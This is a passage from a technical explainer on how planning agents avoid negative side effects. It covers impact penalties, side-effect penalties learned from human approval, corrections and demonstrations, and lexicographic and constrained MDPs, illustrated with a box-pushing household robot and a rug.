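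U(s, a) − β_t · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where U scores the action for the task and a₀ is a cautious default action, such as waiting. After each action, the system receives a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 that indicates how harmful the result was. It then updates the weight:

β_(t+1) = β_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the acceptable average loss and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, one harmful action raises β by 0.095 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so β has no net change when 5 percent of actions are harmful.

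Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after n steps is at most

α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1)/n

where β₀ is the initial weight and β̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the default action in every state. If β̄ is 2 and β₀ is 0, the bound in this example is 26 percent after 100 steps and about 5.2 percent after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

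The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a default action that never causes harm, and a positive penalty for every other action. The guarantee depends on the system always being able to return to the default, so it doesn't cover the car on the motorway. It limits the average rate of harm, which the researchers acknowledge is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

Overman and Bayati compared the adjustable-weight method with fixed-weight AUP in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without harming wildlife. Animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods harmed animals in about 22 to 23 percent of steps, but the adjustable-weight method earned a total reward of 70 instead of 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. In sample runs of 70 steps, it did less harm than fixed-weight AUP in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19),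 when it explored more of the grid. They consider this the right trade-off.

This comparison gives up much of what made impact measures attractive, because the auxiliary functions already penalized harm to each species and the system was told after every step whether it had harmed an animal. In a house, someone or something would have to report each time the robot dirtied a rug.

### Which changes do people mind?

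Adjusting β cannot fix a penalty that treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Raising β eventually makes the controller shut the plant down, while lowering it does not remove the risk of toxic waste.

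In the living room, relative reachability likewise penalizes a robot as much for staining a rug that its owner is about to throw out as for staining one the owner treasures. A penalty on all change could even discourage a robot from doing unexpected good, such as capturing carbon dioxide with no drawback while it performs another task.

Each measure has a place where someone could put this information. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn how much each state matters or which future tasks are likely. A designer using AUP could choose auxiliary rewards for keeping vases intact and floors clean. But as Lindner and colleagues observe, writing value functions that are right across the whole environment brings back the original problem of specifying a reward. (Another possibility is to infer what people value from the way they have arranged a room.)

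Unlike feedback, an impact measure does cover harms that nobody has labelled. Suppose an owner has corrected the robot only about rugs, and a new vase appears on the detour. The penalty learned from those corrections may be zero for breaking the vase. Relative reachability would penalize the robot the first time it broke the vase, provided that the robot's model distinguishes a broken vase from a whole one. Krakovna and colleagues expected, but did not test, that a built-in penalty would be more reliable than human oversight, because what an agent learns from people depends on how varied the situations are in which they guide it.

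They also suggested starting the learned penalty from an impact measure, so that people would need to give less feedback. Lindner and colleagues propose that a high impact score could prompt the robot to ask a question instead of automatically reducing its reward. The robot would then stop at both the vase and the rug that is due to be thrown out, and the owner could tell it to carry on over the rug.

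## How does a robot learn a penalty from a person's feedback?

An owner who stops the robot at the edge of the rug gives it information about one action in one cell. To plan a route, the robot needs a penalty for every action in every state, including cells where nobody has ever watched it push a box. Saisubramanian and colleagues get from one to the other in three steps:

1. The robot collects data about harmful actions, either from a person or by trying actions for itself.
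2. It fits a model to these data that predicts the penalty, R_N(s, a), from features of the situation.
3. It adds the predicted penalties to its MDP as a second reward function and plans again, with a limit on how much task performance it may give up.

The penalty is a separate function from the robot's model of how to push boxes, so a mistaken answer may make the robot take an unnecessary detour but cannot change that model.

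### Turning feedback into labels

Suppose the robot is pushing a box and has reached a cell with four possible moves. Moving north takes the box over a silk carpet, which the owner rates as severe harm, with a penalty of 10. Moving east takes it over an ordinary rug, with a penalty of 5. Moving south or west takes it over bare floor and does no harm. The robot's primary policy, which is optimal for its task alone, is to go north. This cell is invented, but the labelling rules below come from the 2022 paper.

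With random queries, the robot picks a state and an action at random, without repeating a pair, and a person replies with the exact penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal case because few people could give an exact number for the harm of one push from one cell.

Approval also uses random pairs, but the person only approves or disapproves. An approved action gets a penalty of 0 and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty, k. In the experiments, k is 10, the largest penalty in the problem. A strict person disapproves of every harmful action, and a lenient person disapproves only of severe harm.

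To learn from corrections, the robot follows its primary policy while a person watches. If the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the robot and tell it what to do instead, choosing the least harmful action if none is harmless. The robot records a penalty of 0 for the replacement and k for every other action in that state, then continues until the person interrupts again or it reaches the goal. If the person doesn't interrupt an action, the robot records a penalty of 0 for it.

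For demonstrations, the person performs the whole task. At each state, the robot compares the person's action with the one its primary policy would have chosen, instead of imitating the person. It records a penalty of k for its own choice if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. The researchers call this demo-action mismatch.

The last source doesn't require a person during learning. The robot explores a simulator, taking a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise following its primary policy. The simulator returns the exact penalty for whatever the robot does. The researchers tested a conservative strategy (ε = 0.1), a moderate one (0.5) and a radical one (0.9).

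These rules give the following labels for the cell with the carpet and the rug. A dash means the robot learns nothing about that move.

| Feedback | North (carpet) | East (rug) | South (floor) | West (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random queries about all four moves | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict approval of all four moves | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient approval of all four moves | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
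| One correction, from north to south | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One demonstration that goes south | 10 | – | – | – |
| Exploration, once the robot has tried all four | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Approval doesn't show how bad a side effect is, so the robot always learns the wrong penalty for the rug. It learns from a strict owner that the rug is as bad as the carpet, and from a lenient owner that the rug is harmless.

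Worse, the correction assigns a false 10 to the west move, which is safe and which the owner expressed no opinion about. The owner could equally well have sent the robot west, and then south would have received the false 10.

The demonstration's one label is right, but partly by luck. If the robot had planned to go west, it would have recorded 10 for that move merely because the owner went south. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, call this action mismatch noise. They point out that it gets worse as the person becomes more tolerant, because more of the acceptable actions then differ from the demonstrated one.

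The 2022 paper isn't entirely consistent about which actions a demonstration labels. Its labelling rule covers only the action the robot had planned, as in the table, but its discussion of limitations treats every action other than the demonstrated one as unacceptable. Under the second interpretation, the demonstration produces the same four labels as the correction, including the false one.

Exploration gives exact labels but may take a long time to find them. If all four moves are equally likely when the robot acts at random, the conservative strategy tries east on 2.5 percent of its visits to this cell, the moderate strategy on 12.5 percent, and the radical strategy on 22.5 percent. In a real living room, each trial would dirty the rug, and the conservative robot would cross the carpet on 92.5 percent of its visits. A simulator avoids the damage, but its designer has to specify the penalties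 in advance.

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* adds three formats. In annotated approval, the person also classifies each disapproved action as mild or severe, which is enough to get all four labels right without asking for a number. In annotated corrections, the person classifies the action that the robot was about to take. This helps less, because in the example it confirms that north is severe, but under the stated rules east and west keep their incorrect labels of 10.

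In the ranking format, the robot offers two actions and the person picks the safer one, or picks at random if both are safe or both are harmful. The robot marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. Ranking south against west therefore marks a safe move as harmful, and ranking north against east marks a harmful move as safe. Of the six possible pairs in this cell, only north against south and north against west produce two correct penalties. The other two pairs, east against south and east against west, incorrectly give the rug a penalty of 10.

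### From one rug cell to all of them

The labels cover only the pairs that came up, so Saisubramanian and colleagues use a random forest to predict the rest. A single decision tree sorts examples into groups using a series of tests, such as whether the robot is pushing a box, and predicts the average label of the training examples in the same group. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. The researchers tried random combinations of settings for the forest and kept the one with the lowest squared error in three-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to two thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third. They note that any regression method would work.

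The choice of input features matters more. In box-pushing, the forest uses only the surface type and whether the robot is pushing a box, not the robot's coordinates. With three surface types, there are six combinations to learn, compared with 225 cells in a 15-by-15 grid. Once the robot has a few labels for pushing a box over a rug, it predicts the same penalty for doing so on every rug cell in the house.

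Leaving out the coordinates also lets the penalty carry over to a new layout. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a short first account of the method, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) trained a robot on one grid with puddles and pedestrians, then tested it on five others where the start, goal, puddles and pedestrians were in different places. The model used speed, puddle and pedestrian as its features, which allows at most eight combinations. A penalty tied to coordinates would still have applied where the puddles were in the training grid.

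Generalizing in this way averages out errors that vary from state to state, but not an error that the feedback format causes every time. Suppose the robot makes ten uninterrupted pushes over bare floor, each labeled 0, before the owner stops it at the carpet and sends it south. For simplicity, the surface feature here describes the floor the box is pushed over. The move south adds another 0 for bare floor, and the move west adds the false 10. The average label for pushing a box over bare floor is then 10/12, or about 0.8, which is close to the truth and gets closer with more uninterrupted pushes. But a strict owner gives the rug a 10 every time, so its average stays at 10 no matter how many questions the robot asks.

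The 2026 study uses a random forest to predict a category (no harm, mild or severe) and then converts the category to a penalty. Its illustration starts with a state that has four actions. A person using annotated approval says that the third action is mildly harmful, but the model has so little data that it still predicts all four are safe. The robot then uses plain approval to ask about the first action in a similar state, and the person disapproves. After retraining, the model predicts severe harm for the first action and mild harm for the third, although nobody has commented on the third action in this second state.

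The price of sharing labels is that exceptions disappear. Like relative reachability, the learned penalty treats a treasured rug and one due to be thrown out alike, unless some feature distinguishes them. The 2020 account states the underlying assumption, which is that harm correlates with features the robot already has. It doesn't require the features to be perfect. (A robot with no surface sensor at all has a more serious problem.)

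### Box-pushing and driving

The 2022 experiments compared all of these sources in simulated box-pushing and driving, with five instances of each on 15-by-15 grids. The box-pushing instances differed in where the box started and where the harmful surfaces lay. In the driving grids, a move has a cost of 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed, so the robot's primary policy favours driving fast, even through puddles. An oracle, a program standing in for the person, simulated the human feedback. The researchers allowed up to 7,000 queries and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution.

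Two reference robots mark the limits of what learning could achieve. One never asks anything, follows its primary policy, and incurs the highest penalty. The other has perfect knowledge of the side effects and avoids them or, when it can't, chooses the least harmful action.

The paper presents most of its results as graphs, and its text describes them mainly by their order.

| Feedback | Side effects avoidable | Side effects unavoidable (box-pushing only) |
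|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Effective with few samples | Similar |
| Random queries | Large reduction by 500 samples | Similar |
| Strict approval | Large reduction by 500 samples | Worse |
| Lenient approval | Held back by mild harms it never learns about | Similar |
| Demonstrations | Unreliable even with a larger budget, but better than no queries | As good as the other formats |
| Exploration | Learns within a reasonable number of episodes at all three values of ε | As good as random queries |

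Side effects are always avoidable in the driving problem because the robot can slow down at a puddle. To make them unavoidable in box-pushing, the researchers removed every route to the goal that stayed on the harmless surface. They let the robot lose up to 15 percent of its expected task performance to reduce the damage, because the avoidable problems had typically required no greater loss.

Strict approval does worse in these grids because severity now matters. If one route crosses a single cell of silk carpet and another, one step longer, crosses a single cell of ordinary rug, both have a learned penalty of 10 after strict approval. The planner breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot takes the shorter route and ruins the carpet. If there is also an acceptable route over bare floor, its learned penalty is 0, so the robot takes it and overestimating the rug's penalty does no harm.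 With lenient approval, the robot crosses the rug even when a clean route exists, but it correctly avoids the carpet when every route crosses carpet or rug.

Saisubramanian and colleagues don't explain why demonstrations catch up. One possibility is that a person with no clean route pushes the box over the mildest surface available. That surface gets a penalty of 0 if the robot's plan matches the person's choice, while any worse surface the robot would have crossed instead gets a 10. The resulting penalties would resemble those learned from lenient approval, which also does well enough here.

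Even with better labels, the person may demonstrate a detour that is longer than the robot's slack permits. The robot then has evidence that its own route is harmful but may not be able to take the safe one.

Counting samples makes corrections seem to take less effort than they do. One correction labels all four moves in a cell, while one approval labels only one. The count also leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot do nothing wrong, and the researchers say such constant oversight may be infeasible in many settings. Approval also takes effort. At ten seconds an answer, 500 queries would take about 83 minutes and 7,000 would take more than 19 hours. People may also find it hard to judge one action in isolation, without knowing what the robot is trying to do.

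The researchers also tested a robot that used a weighted sum based on the relative reachability formula, with a penalty learned from random queries as the measure of deviation. They reported results for a weight of 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training. This robot performed badly at every budget. With a perfect penalty function, it did far better and sometimes came close to the robot with perfect knowledge. Random queries worked well for the main method, so the weighted sum seems to have been more sensitive to errors in what the robot had learned.

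An earlier version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, from 2024, repeated the comparison in three other simulations: a city with grass and puddles, a room with vases, and a box-pushing task with hazard zones. Corrections again needed the least feedback. Demonstrations required less supervision but prevented less harm. Ranking was also less effective, and approval needed more samples.

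One of its results doesn't fit the explanation above. Annotated approval performed about as well as plain approval, even though the city and the vase room had no harmless route, so information about severity should have helped. Perhaps neither format had enough samples for the benefit of the extra detail to show. The 2024 robot also combined its task and its penalty in a fixed weighted sum, so the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable.

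### Where the labels come from

False labels explain only part of the ranking. Corrections do best despite producing many false labels, while demonstrations do worst and may produce fewer. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute much of the difference to sampling bias, because the data for each format come from different parts of the state space.

A map of the driving grids shows how often each source queried each region, using 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 trials for exploration. Random queries and approval covered the most ground because the robot picks states at random. Exploration covered the least and stayed close to the primary policy's route. The three exploration strategies performed similarly, even though one acted at random nine times as often as another.

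Exploration still reduced the harm effectively, so broad coverage cannot be essential. The researchers argue that states near the original route are often the ones the robot needs for its task, so learning about those is often enough. The shared features also help, because a robot that has driven fast through a few puddles, with and without pedestrians nearby, doesn't need to visit every puddle.

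Demonstrations have the opposite problem, because they follow the person's route instead of the robot's. An owner who takes the 14-step detour never pushes the box over the rug. The robot records a penalty for the rug only in cells on the owner's route where its own plan would have taken it onto the rug, such as the point where the two routes part. As Saisubramanian and colleagues put it, the robot doesn't receive enough negative samples, and it learns nothing about states the demonstrations leave out.

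Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 while studying a related problem. Their agents learned in a simulator and then moved to a world with a feature that the simulator lacked. The researchers wanted to predict "blind spots", situations in which the agent's learned action would be unacceptable. One test used a game called Catcher, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the modified version, some of the fruit is bad and the agent should avoid it, but its inputs don't distinguish bad fruit from good.

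An expert who demonstrates the game moves away from bad fruit, so the data come from positions at a safe distance. Corrections provide data from positions where the agent is in danger, because it heads for the bad fruit until the expert stops it.

The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted most. These are the scores for states that did not appear in the feedback:

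| Feedback in Catcher | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the agent's actions in random states | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Comparison with the expert's action in random states | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Comparison with a full demonstration | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Full demonstration, then a verdict on each mismatch | 0.453 | 0.152 |

With a strict expert, choosing states at random roughly doubled the score, and it made almost no difference whether the expert judged the agent's action or performed their own. With a lenient expert, corrections did much better than demonstrations because the expert stepped in only when the agent was close to a serious mistake. The gap between random states and corrections is much wider here than any that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, but the two studies measure different things. Missing any blind spot lowers the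 model's F1 score, while a robot that has replanned is penalized only for the harmful states it enters.

In the last row of the table, the expert reviews each mismatch. This removes the false alarms, so the labels are more accurate, yet the predictions get worse because the review leaves too few examples of blind spots to train a good classifier.

Corrections also worked better than unreviewed demonstrations when the agents used their predictions in play, asking the expert for the best action whenever they expected a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which flying high near certain pipes was dangerous and the agent could not identify those pipes. With a lenient expert, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored about 13. An agent that learned from corrections scored −125 and asked for help 14 percent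 of the time, while one that learned from unreviewed demonstrations scored −186 and asked 23 percent of the time.

With reviewed demonstrations, the agent scored −373, which is worse than never asking for help. The expert had begun by flying low, and the agent's different action in those opening states was correctly judged acceptable in the review. The agent therefore didn't ask for help there and flew high, into a dangerous region that no demonstration had entered. Without the review, false alarms about these actions had made the agent ask for help before it reached that region.

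## How does the robot weigh its task against the learned penalty?

With a learned penalty function, the robot can compare routes across the room by both length and penalty. The short route takes 10 steps and has a penalty of 10. The detour takes 14 steps and has no penalty. To choose between them, the planner needs a rule for how many extra steps to accept to keep the rug clean. The rule can be a weight on the penalty, a limit on how much task performance the robot may give up, or a limit on how much harm it may do.

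### A weighted sum

The simplest rule merges the two functions into one reward:

R(s, a) − w · R_N(s, a)

Impact measures have the same form, with a measure of change in place of the learned penalty. Without discounting, the short route scores −10 − 10w and the detour scores −14, so the robot takes the detour when w is greater than 0.4.

Any standard planner can solve this problem, usually faster than one that keeps the objectives separate. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, timed both kinds on real road maps. On the same processor, planning for Austin took 99 seconds with the weighted sum and 433 with ranked objectives. The times for New York were much closer, about 14,500 and 16,200 seconds.

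The weight acts as an exchange rate between steps and harm. At w = 0.5, the robot will walk up to 5 extra steps to prevent 10 units of harm. That is sensible if the owner has such a rate in mind, but steps and harm have different units. If the owner had rated each rug cell at 50 instead of 5, the critical weight would drop to 0.04, even if the owner's opinion of the rug had not changed. Saisubramanian and colleagues give this difference in units as one reason to avoid weighted sums, since their robot would have to trade the time taken to push a box against the cost of cleaning a rug.

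A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose another route takes 12 steps and crosses one rug cell, for a penalty of 5. Its score is −12 − 5w. The short route scores higher than this when w is below 0.4, and the detour does when w is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, all three routes tie at −14. No weight gives the compromise the highest score outright, even if the owner would accept two extra steps but not four.

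Wray and colleagues prove a related result with a four-state example, in which no set of weights produces the same policy as their ranked objectives. Their example relies on a ranking that changes from state to state, so it doesn't apply directly to the box-pushing robot, whose ranking is fixed.

### Task first, with slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the objectives instead. Their formulation is a lexicographic MDP, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only to separate words that share the first. The robot's original model gains a second reward function and two other parts:

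- The states S, actions A and transition function T stay the same.
- The reward becomes a pair, R = [R₁, R₂], where R₁ is the reward for the task and R₂ is the learned penalty R_N.
- The order o ranks the task above the reduction of side effects.
- The slack δ ≥ 0 is the largest loss of expected task reward that the robot may accept in order to reduce side effects.

With δ = 0, the robot protects the rug only if a clean route also takes 10 steps. With δ = 2, it can take either the 10-step or the 12-step route, so it picks the one that crosses a single rug cell. With δ = 4, the clean detour is also available, and the robot takes it. The owner states the limit in steps, and rating each rug cell at 50 instead of 5 would not change these choices.

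*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Its procedure keeps every policy whose value on the top-ranked objective is within a tolerance of the best, then filters those policies in the same way on the next objective, and so on.

The drawback of slack, compared with a weight, is that the robot will use all of it for any reduction in the predicted penalty, however small. If the model predicts a penalty of 0.02 for the short route and 0.01 for the detour, the robot walks four extra steps because of a difference that is probably noise.

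### Calculating the slack

An owner may have no idea how many extra steps a clean rug requires. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that calculates the smallest slack with which the robot can avoid side effects altogether. Here it is with the numbers for the rug, undiscounted:

1. Set δ to infinity as a provisional answer.
2. Solve the original MDP for the task alone and record the value at the start. This is −10.
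3. Disable every action that can cause a side effect by setting its transition probabilities to zero. The robot can no longer push the box over a rug cell.
4. Check whether the robot can still complete the task. If it can't, return infinity.
5. Otherwise, solve the reduced MDP for the task alone. The best remaining route has a value of −14.
6. Return the absolute difference between the two values, which is 4.

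With γ = 0.95, the values are −8.03 and −10.25, and the slack is about 2.22.

The paper proves that when the side effect is avoidable, no smaller slack is enough to avoid it. A policy that causes no side effects can't use any of the disabled actions, so it is also a policy for the reduced MDP. Its value can't exceed −14, the best value in that MDP. It therefore loses at least 4, and the detour loses exactly 4.

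If the rug covers the whole floor, step 3 disables every push and the algorithm returns infinity, which means that no sacrifice of task performance would produce a clean delivery. The owner then has to choose a finite slack instead. They also have to do this when the calculated value is more than they will tolerate.

The proof assumes that the algorithm knows exactly which actions cause harm and that the planner solves both MDPs optimally. A robot that has learned from feedback can only predict which actions cause harm. In the earlier example with one correction and ten uninterrupted pushes, the robot learned a penalty of about 0.8 for pushing a box over bare floor. If it disabled every action with a predicted penalty above zero, it would rule out the whole room and wrongly conclude that the harm was unavoidable. A practical version needs a threshold, which brings back a parameter that someone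 has to choose.

Avoiding all harm may also sacrifice too much task performance. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where a slack of half the optimal task value removes the harm completely, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of only 3. Many owners would prefer the smaller slack, but the algorithm reports only the larger one.

### A cap on harm

The last option is to limit the harm and let the robot do its task as well as it can within that limit. This is a constrained MDP, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes as maximizing one expected utility subject to constraints on the expected values of others. For the robot, the problem is:

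maximize V_R(π) subject to V_N(π) ≤ c

V_R is the expected task reward under policy π, V_N is the expected total penalty, and c is the cap. If the robot must pick one of the two original routes, it goes around the rug whenever the cap is below 10.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [V_R(π) − λ(V_N(π) − c)]

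The expression inside the brackets is a weighted sum, with λ in place of w. Here the algorithm searches for the weight, and the designer chooses only the cap. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) uses this link between caps and weighted sums to solve capped problems in which an agent has to reach a goal.

A simple search raises λ when the penalty is above the cap and lowers it when the penalty is below, much as Overman and Bayati adjust the weight of their impact measure. Suppose the cap is 1, λ starts at 0, and after each trip the robot subtracts the cap from the penalty and adds 0.02 times the result to λ. Three trips over the rug bring λ to 0.54, so the robot switches to the detour. Each clean trip then lowers λ by 0.02 until it returns to 0.4, where the routes tie and the robot may cross the rug again. In the long run it crosses on about one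 trip in ten, which satisfies a cap on the average penalty but still leaves the owner with a dirty rug.

| Rule | What someone chooses | When the robot takes the 14-step detour | If the rug covers the whole floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weight w | w above 0.4 | It crosses by the route with the best total score |
| Task first, with slack | The slack δ | δ of at least 4 steps | It does the least harm it can within the slack |
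| Cap on harm | The cap c | c below 10 | It has no permitted policy if c is too low |

The table covers only policies that always take the same route from the same starting point.

Slack is also a kind of cap, but on lost task performance. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) uses slack this way to solve lexicographic problems. For the rug, its method would first find the lowest expected number of steps, 10, then add the slack of 4 and minimize the penalty subject to a cap of 14 expected steps. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) treats ranked and constrained problems as special cases of one model, in which slack connects each objective to those that depend on it.

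The choice between the two caps depends partly on which limit a person can state in advance. Miura and colleagues argue that a tolerable loss relative to the best possible performance is often easier to specify than an absolute limit on cost. Unlike a cap on harm, a cap on this loss can always be met, because the policy that is best for the task satisfies it.

Both versions sometimes require the robot to choose at random. If the slack is 3 and there are only two routes, a robot that always takes the same one has to cross the rug. If it takes the detour three times in four, its expected loss is 3 steps and its expected penalty falls from 10 to 2.5. Miura and colleagues show that random policies can beat every fixed policy, and note that finding the best fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem. An owner may not want a robot that spares the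 rug only on most days, because a single crossing leaves a stain that later detours don't remove.

### Slack at every step

So far, δ has limited the loss over the whole journey. The original algorithm for lexicographic MDPs enforces it differently, by restricting the actions available in each state. If Q₁(s, a) is the task value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for the task afterward, the robot may consider only actions that satisfy

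max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)δ

Wray and colleagues chose this η so that the robot's total loss stays within the slack δ, whichever permitted actions it takes. Even if the robot loses η at every step forever, its total loss is η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

In the room with the rug, this rule forbids the detour. The calculated slack is 2.22, so η is 0.05 × 2.22, or about 0.11. The goal is straight ahead, and the detour begins with two steps sideways. After the first, the shortest way to the goal takes 12 steps in total instead of 10, which lowers the task value from −8.03 to −9.19. This loss of 1.17 is more than ten times what the rule allows. The second sideways step loses another 1.11, and every later step is optimal from the robot's new position. Discounted to the start, the two losses add up to 1.17 + 0.95 × 1.11, or 2.22. This total equals the slack, but the rule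 still forbids the detour because it spreads the slack over infinitely many steps and the detour uses it all in two.

Raising the slack δ to about 23 would allow the first sideways step, but the limit would no longer guarantee a delivery. A robot that wandered forever and never delivered the box would lose only about 12, because a reward of −1 per step has a discounted total of −20. The robot could keep the rug clean by moving back and forth between its first cell and the one beside it.

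Without discounting, the formula gives η = 0 for any slack, so the robot can never leave the set of shortest routes.

Wray and colleagues, who invented the rule, knew it was strict and say that the bound can be relaxed in practice. Miura and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, go further, saying that restricting actions state by state overconstrains the robot. They credit a second 2015 paper, by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, with showing that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack.

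It is unclear which version produced the published results on side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the per-state formula as background, but define slack for their own problem as a limit on the whole policy. They describe their solver only as a lexicographic variant of LAO*, a search algorithm that examines just the states it needs, and don't explain how it enforces the limit.

The driving experiment suggests a looser rule than the formula. Slowing down for a puddle adds one unit of cost. Even if the car slowed at every step of an endless journey, the discounted extra cost would only approach 20, so the calculated slack is always below 20 and η is always below 1. Under the per-state rule, the car could choose between equally fast routes but could never slow down for a puddle. Yet the paper reports large reductions in harm and names slow driving as the way to avoid it. The solver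 therefore probably applied the slack in total rather than per state, or used a larger η.

Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches. In a simulated rescue mission, gradually increasing the per-state allowance made travel time and fuel use jump suddenly, while a total limit gave a smoother trade-off. In one of three racetrack layouts, the per-state method gave up no time to improve the other objectives, although the two methods' results were not very different.

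Enforcing the total limit takes more computation. The standard method is a linear program with a variable x(s, a) for the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. It minimizes the sum of x(s, a) · R_N(s, a), keeps the expected task cost within the cap, and requires the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it. The program needs variables for every state. In rescue problems on a 5-by-5 grid, some with almost 90 million states, it solved none of the test cases within an hour and 2 GB of memory. A search that added states only as needed solved most of the cases after generating a few thousand states.

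### The slack experiment

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested how much the amount of slack matters. They calculated the minimum slack for each avoidable problem in box-pushing and driving, then let the robot plan with 40 to 100 percent of that amount, using penalties it had already learned.

More slack tended to reduce the penalty, while the cost of the task rose only slightly. The researchers conclude that the calculated values are reasonable. But the gradual improvement depends on the layout. In the room with two routes, a robot that never chooses at random would gain nothing from 40, 60 or 90 percent of the slack, because no route takes more than 10 but fewer than 14 steps. A grid with several harmful patches allows partial improvements, since the robot can avoid some patches and cross others.

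When harm was unavoidable, the researchers let the robot give up as much as 15 percent of the discounted task value, but that limit may not suit other rooms. The detour around the rug reduces that value by about 28 percent, so a robot limited to 15 percent would cross the rug on every trip.

The weighted sum based on relative reachability did badly with a learned penalty, and the rug example suggests how errors in the penalty could cause this. Suppose the robot has wrongly learned a penalty of 0.8 for every push over bare floor. The short route then has a total penalty of 16.4 and the detour 11.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 5.2. The weight needed to choose the detour rises from 0.4 to about 0.77. A robot with a slack of 4 still takes the detour, because it only has to find which permitted route has the lower penalty.

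The comparison wasn't quite even, however. The researchers calculated a separate slack for each problem when testing the ranked method, but all their reported results for the weighted sum used a weight of 0.8, which they chose from values between 0.1 and 0.9. They stopped at 0.9 because the task was supposed to take priority, but a weight has no natural upper limit of 1 when the units are arbitrary. The results are good evidence that one fixed weight is fragile, but weaker evidence that the weighted sum would still have done worse than the ranked method with a weight chosen for each problem.

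### When the harm is safety-critical

Because the robot ranks the task first, the size of the penalty doesn't affect how much task performance it gives up. Suppose a toddler is sitting on the rug, and the shortest route that keeps clear of the child takes 16 steps. With a slack of 4, the robot compares penalties only between routes of at most 14 steps, so it will take a route that endangers the child whether the penalty is 10 or 10 million.

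When the harm is serious, the robot should therefore reverse the order and first find the policies with the lowest risk, then pick the fastest of them. It then takes the 16-step route, or a longer one if needed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates this order with an agent that has four steps to act. A high reward lies to the right, but the best policy under this order is to go left, where the agent is safer.

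A strict version of this order has the opposite fault, because even an infinitesimal gain in safety justifies any loss in performance. If moving the box at all involves a one-in-a-billion chance of touching the child, the safest policy is to stand still and never deliver it. Miura and colleagues prove that a ranked problem has an optimal policy that reaches the goal, but their proof requires every policy that might never reach it to have an infinite cost on the top-ranked objective. An objective that counts steps meets this condition, but one that counts injuries does not, since a motionless robot causes none.

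The robot must therefore tolerate some risk, and a cap on harm works better here than it does for the rug. If the penalty is 1 for a journey with a collision and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a collision, so the designer can set a limit such as one in a million. When no policy meets the limit, the planner finds no solution, which is a nuisance if only a rug is at stake but a good reason for the robot to stop if a child is in the way.

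Adding up penalties is also questionable for serious harm, because enough small harms can outweigh a large one. A planner in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first minimizes the worst single cost on the journey, then considers ordinary total costs. By that measure, hitting any number of cardboard boxes (5 each) is better than hitting one glass bowl (10). The planner has to record the worst cost so far as part of the state, which makes the problem larger. Also, once the robot has hit one bowl, hitting another doesn't increase the top-priority cost.

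A robot can rank its objectives differently in different states. Wray and colleagues designed a model that allows this and tested it on a car that can drive itself only on main roads. While the driver is alert, the car puts travel time first, with 10 seconds of slack to favour roads where it can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it puts reducing the effort of manual driving first and accepts a longer route to do so. A household robot could likewise put the delivery first in an empty room and people's safety first in an occupied one, provided that its state records whether anyone is there.

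## What should the robot ask, and where?

Every label takes somebody's time, and some questions are much more useful than others. If an owner has already allowed fifty pushes over bare floor, asking about another adds almost no information, while one question about the silk carpet could keep the robot from damaging it. A robot that can ask only a limited number of questions can use fewer of them by asking about whole features of the room, such as the rug, or by choosing carefully which actions to ask about and in which format.

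### Asking for permission

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot asks about features. It treats every unknown feature as locked and has to ask only if that leaves it without a plan.

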